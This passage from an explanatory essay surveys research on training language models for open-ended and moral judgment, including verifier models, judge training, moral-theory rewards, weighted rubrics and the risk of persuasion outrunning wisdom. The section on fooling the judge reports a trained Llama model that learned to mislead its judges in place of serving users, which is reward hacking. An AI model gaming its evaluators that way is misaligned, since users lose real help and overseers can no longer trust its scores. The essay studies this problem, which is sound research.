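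### Looser answer keys

Some questions have a definite answer that people can word in many ways, and a simple checking program will reject good answers because of their wording. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) replaced the program with a language model that compares each response with a reference answer and gives a graded score instead of a yes or no. Using a verifier with 7 billion parameters, they trained a model of the same size that beat a 72-billion-parameter model by 8.6%.

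Training with a verifier that makes too many mistakes can make a model worse. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, trained copies of one small model on problems with answers such as formulas and matrices. They first tested their verifiers on 168 disputed answers, where one verifier agreed with people 83% of the time and another 95%. Training with the 95% verifier raised the small model's average score from 13.3 to 31.8, while training with the 83% verifier lowered it to 9.5.

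Both methods depend on a reference answer. For the flood wall, that would be somebody's recommendation, and the verifier would reward the model for agreeing with it.

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, turned open-ended requests into questions with an exact answer. They took about 20,000 pairs of responses from existing preference data, which label one response in each pair as better. The model saw the request with the two responses in random order and had to choose A or B, so a program could check its answer against the label.

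The model therefore practised judging responses, and the researchers tested whether it also got better at writing them. At first its responses became very short, because the judging questions could be answered with a single letter. Mixing in a little ordinary training with a reward model countered this. Practice at judging did carry over to writing, since the combination beat training with the reward model alone by an average of 3.29 points across seven benchmarks for one model and 2.6 for another.

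Whoever labels the pair still decides which letter is "right". If one response recommends the wall and the other opposes it, a shopkeeper and a villager could choose opposite labels, and the program would grade against either label with perfect accuracy.

### Training a judge on mathematics

Another possible route from checkable tasks to value judgments is to train a judge model on answers known to be right or wrong, then use it where nobody has an answer key. Aggarwal and colleagues tested the first part of this. They collected a small model's attempts at hard maths problems and had a strong model mark each one right or wrong. They then used RLVR to train a 32-billion-parameter judge to reach the same verdicts without seeing a reference answer. Finally, they trained the small model on 3,000 problems, using the judge's verdicts as the only reward.

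| Source of the reward | Average on five maths contests (%) | Physics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.2 | 15.6 |
| A reward model specialised in mathematics | 36.1 | 16.2 |
| The judge, before its own training | 41.9 | 16.5 |
| The judge, after its own training | 43.4 | 18.8 |

The method worked, though most of the gain in mathematics came from using a capable judge, even without training it. Training the judge added 1.5 points in mathematics, where results improved in four of the five contests. It added 2.3 points in physics, which the small model hadn't practised. Training didn't make a judge with only 1.7 billion parameters more useful.

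The judge's new skill was also narrow. When the researchers trained it on attempts by either of two other models, it got better at marking that model's work, but its rewards then helped the small model less than the untrained judge's had (41.1% or 40.4%, against 41.9%). Practice at marking one model's mathematics carried over poorly to another's, so it probably wouldn't carry over easily to essays about what the town owes the village.

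Aggarwal's group found evidence of transfer within mathematics and physics, but did not test whether it extends to open-ended judgment. For everyday requests, they used an untrained judge, which did about as well as reward models or better, and they left training one to future work.

### When a model learns to fool the judge

A judge that grades a fixed set of responses well may still fail once a model has been trained against it for a long time. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), from Meta and Yale, studied this problem. The researchers used a strong model as the "gold-standard" judge, in place of the truth, and trained smaller judges to reproduce its grades. Some of the smaller judges reasoned before grading, and others graded immediately. The researchers then trained other models against the smaller judges and had the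 gold-standard judge grade the results.

Models trained against the judges that didn't reason ended up scoring nearly perfectly with those judges but poorly with the gold standard, the usual sign of reward hacking. Making those judges larger only delayed the reward hacking. Models trained against the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold standard too. On a creative-writing benchmark, a separate judge preferred one of these models, a small Llama model, to the comparison model in about 90% of contests, slightly above DeepSeek-R1's score.

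The researchers then read about 100 of the Llama model's responses and found that it had learned to mislead the judges consistently instead of doing what users asked. They rewrote the gold standard's instructions several times to describe the trick, but it still gave high marks.

Tests of the judges beforehand would not have predicted this. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and a 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8. Giving the larger judge rubrics written by the gold standard raised its agreement to 89.7, but models trained against it still ended up reward hacking. High scores from a second judge are also weak protection if the same trick works on both. That is a reason for people to read samples from experiments such as Yin's, where judge models scored the conversations.

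People could spot this trick because the responses plainly failed to do what the user wanted. An essay on the flood wall could mislead a judge more subtly, for example by describing the village's losses with great sympathy but giving them no weight in the recommendation. A reader moved by the sympathy might miss this too.

### Teaching a moral theory by name

In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) trained models on moral questions by choosing a moral theory and treating its verdicts as the correct answers. They started with 680 dilemmas that divide people, each with two possible actions. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma as a utilitarian, as a deontologist (who asks what duty requires or forbids) and as a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do). In one dilemma, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but soon will. Claude chose to kill the soldier when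 reasoning as a utilitarian and refused when reasoning as a deontologist or a virtue ethicist.

An and Du trained three copies of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, one for each theory, on 119 dilemmas where the theories disagreed. A copy earned 3 points for choosing its theory's action, lost 1 for choosing the other and lost 3 if its choice was unclear. It could earn up to 2 more for using words from a list associated with its theory. The bonus is too small for the wrong action to outscore the right one, but it rewards a copy for sounding utilitarian even if those words add nothing to its argument.

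They then gave the copies 50 new dilemmas without mentioning any theory. On a scale from 0 to 1, the utilitarian copy's alignment with its theory rose from 0.207 to 0.964. The deontological copy rose from 0.207 to 0.657 and then declined with further training. The virtue-ethics copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586.

The scale makes these changes look larger than they are. If s is the share of dilemmas in which a model picks a theory's action, the theory's score is

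score = e^(s/τ) / (sum of e^(s/τ) over the three theories),

where τ is a constant that controls how much the formula stretches differences. With τ at 0.1, for instance, a score of 0.964 would mean that the model followed utilitarianism about 40 percentage points more often than either other theory, not that it made the utilitarian choice 96% of the time. An and Du also reported each copy's best score during training on the same 50 dilemmas, which favours lucky peaks.

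Still, a shift this large suggests that about a hundred examples can give a model a leaning that it applies to new cases. But the copy may have learned something simpler than utilitarianism. In the soldier's case, the utilitarian acts and the others hold back. If the other dilemmas often follow this pattern, a copy could score well by preferring action, without comparing consequences. Testing it on dilemmas where the utilitarian holds back would show whether it was only preferring action.

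If the council asked all three copies about the wall, it might get conflicting advice. Training would have made each copy more faithful to its theory, but the council would still have to decide which theory to follow.

### Rewarding the better argument

Developers could reward good arguments rather than particular verdicts, and hope that good judgment follows. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this at Google DeepMind with a small Gemma model in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026). They took 156 dilemmas from four classic works, including *Les Misérables*, and used a logic program to confirm that in each one a person could fulfil either of two duties but not both. They paired each dilemma with each of five moral theories to make 780 prompts.

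For each prompt, the model wrote eight answers. The same model then compared every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and chose the better argument each time. If its choice changed, the pair counted as a tie. Answers that won more comparisons earned more reward, with a deduction for being longer than the others.

Before training, the model already judged arguments reasonably well. On 15,000 pairs of arguments written by people, it agreed with human raters 78.5% of the time when it gave a consistent choice, and 93.3% of the time when the raters' preference was strongest. The researchers tested the trained model on moral questions from other sources.

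| What the tests measured | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3 | 6.6 |
| Advice is hedged or indirect | 25.5 | 6.2 |
| Model sides with whoever is telling the story | 45.3 | 44.0 |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Model picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5 | 53.4 |

The model became more decisive and less sensitive to the order of the options, but its judgment did not improve on the other measures. It wrote "must" and "should" much more often. It sided with the narrator about as often as before, no matter which person in the quarrel was narrating.

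Accepting a question's framing can matter even more. If the council asks whether the wall should be three metres high or four, a decisive model might recommend four metres regardless of the order of the options, without addressing whether the wall should be built. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts relies on the premise that is easiest to find, which is the one in the prompt. They haven't tested this directly, but one result is consistent with it. Showing the untrained model four chosen examples made it even more decisive and cut order-dependent verdicts to 2.1%, while its acceptance of users' framing rose to 29.0%.

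The increase in framing acceptance and the drop in accuracy are both small, and the fable test assumes that each fable has one correct moral. The researchers trained only one size of model, once per setup, though two variants of the training also improved consistency without improving judgment. A better judge might have rewarded better arguments. The experiment shows that a common sign of good judgment, giving the same verdict when the options change places, can improve without moral judgment itself improving, but it doesn't rule out that practice at arguing could improve moral judgment.

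### Two rubrics, opposite winners

A rubric writer turns "good advice" into criteria that a judge model can check, much as Simon's architect turns a client's wishes into definite requirements. Simon could say that these criteria provide the missing test, so training can proceed as it does for medical advice.

Rittel and Webber would answer that the people who wrote the rubric made the value judgment when they wrote it. Suppose a model gives the council two answers. Answer A recommends building the wall now and compensating the village afterwards. Answer B recommends waiting for the village's consent and looking into storing water upstream, even though the town might flood in the meantime. The town's engineer and the village's lawyer each write a rubric, using the same five criteria but different weights.

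| Criterion | A meets it | B meets it | Engineer's weight | Lawyer's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates the extra water in the village | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Chooses the plan with the least expected total damage | Yes | No | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Protects the town before the next flood season | Yes | No | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sends no extra water to the village without its consent | No | Yes | 0.3 | 1.0 |
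| Considers something besides a wall or doing nothing | No | Yes | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Reward for A** | | | **0.82** | **0.48** |
| **Reward for B** | | | **0.48** | **0.82** |

Each rubric's weights add up to 3.3. Under the engineer's rubric, A earns 2.7 points and B earns 1.6. The lawyer's rubric reverses the result. If these were the only two attempts, DeepSeek's scoring rule would give the winner +1 and the loser −1 under either rubric.

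A more accurate judge would not change this, because the judge is already assumed to check every criterion correctly under both rubrics. Keeping only the criterion that the engineer and the lawyer weight equally would not help either. Both answers meet it, so they would earn the same reward and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

Rubrics can still improve the reasoning behind either answer. The engineer and the lawyer might agree on a rubric that rewards advice for estimating the harm correctly, answering the best objection to its own recommendation, and saying what new information would change it. A model trained on that rubric could become a better adviser to both without favouring either answer. *MoReBench* graded reasoning in a similar way, although critics found many of its criteria too narrow.

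Because the weights are visible, the two sides could negotiate them before training begins. The result would have some claim to fairness because both sides had accepted the weights, not because the model was good at mathematics. But negotiators can only put weights on considerations they have thought of. Like Simon's architect, they would have to keep adding considerations as the model's answers brought new ones to mind.

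### How would anyone notice a missing idea?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses a similar problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), an essay on using AI to help make later AI safe. Experiments can test the empirical part of that research, but some of it is conceptual, such as working out what it would mean for a system to be trustworthy. Carlsmith argues that conceptual work is harder to evaluate because experiments provide less feedback on it and people have to rely more on their own judgment of the arguments.

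An evaluator needs to find the errors in an argument and also notice any important insight the author missed, which can't be done by looking for incorrect statements. A report on the flood wall could have accurate forecasts, fair summaries of both sides and no contradictions, yet never mention the farmland upstream. A council that hadn't thought of the farmland either would probably be satisfied with the report.

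Evaluators can get a rough estimate of what is missing by comparing independent lists, as ecologists do when they estimate an animal population from two rounds of trapping. Suppose experts list 20 considerations, a model lists 25, and 15 appear on both lists. The estimated total is

20 × 25 / 15 ≈ 33.

The two lists contain 30 different considerations, so about three are probably missing from both. This estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make a consideration more likely to be on the other. Models learn from human writing, so they tend to share people's blind spots, and the number missing is probably higher. The method also counts a trivial omission the same as one that would change the decision.

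One reply to Carlsmith's concern is that demand for useful science will force progress. Companies want AI that can choose promising hypotheses and frame problems in new ways, and they will pay for better methods of evaluating this work. Those methods could then help with philosophy and policy. A laboratory that keeps missing good ideas will eventually fall behind one that finds them, even if nobody can tell at first which ideas it missed.

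This reply is convincing where results eventually show which work was better. A poor theory makes poor predictions, and a company can compare the drugs that two research programmes produce. Moral advice can't be tested this way, because the next flood won't show whether the town had the right to build. The market could also reward bad advice. Only the council pays for it, so an adviser who keeps overlooking the villagers' claim might lose no customers.

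### Persuasion is easier to check than wisdom

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI and philosophy, worries that AI's power to persuade will grow faster than its philosophical skill. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), Dai points out that developers can measure persuasion more easily. They can ask what someone believes before and after hearing an argument, but to check whether that person was right to change their mind, they would need to know what good moral reasoning is, which philosophers still dispute.

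Persuasion is a checkable task in the sense used in RLVR. A developer could reward a model whenever a reader came to support the wall, and collect thousands of these rewards in a day. Nobody has an equally good signal for whether readers ended up with a wiser view of what the town owes the village. Training a model to defend people against manipulation is also hard, because the model has to distinguish manipulation from arguments that deserve to change someone's mind.

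The experiments with judges make this worry more concrete. Liu's group trained a Llama model that learned to win over its judge without doing the task. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues warn that their method could produce persuasive rationalisations for a verdict chosen in advance, because it taught the model to argue for any assigned theory in the same confident style. Neither experiment measured effects on human readers, who might be harder to fool than the judges in some ways and easier in others.

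Researchers can measure part of the problem with questions whose answers they know but their readers don't. They could have a model argue for the true answer to some readers and for a false one to others. Suppose it convinces 80% of readers when it argues for the truth and 70% when it argues for the falsehood. If a reader begins with no idea which side is right, finding the argument convincing should raise their confidence only from 50% to

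0.8 / (0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 53%.

Developers could reward a model for widening the gap between the two rates instead of for convincing people. That would favour arguments that persuade mainly when their conclusions are true. But the training would still use checkable questions, and the gap might close when the model argued about the wall, where nobody can tell which readers it enlightened and which it misled.
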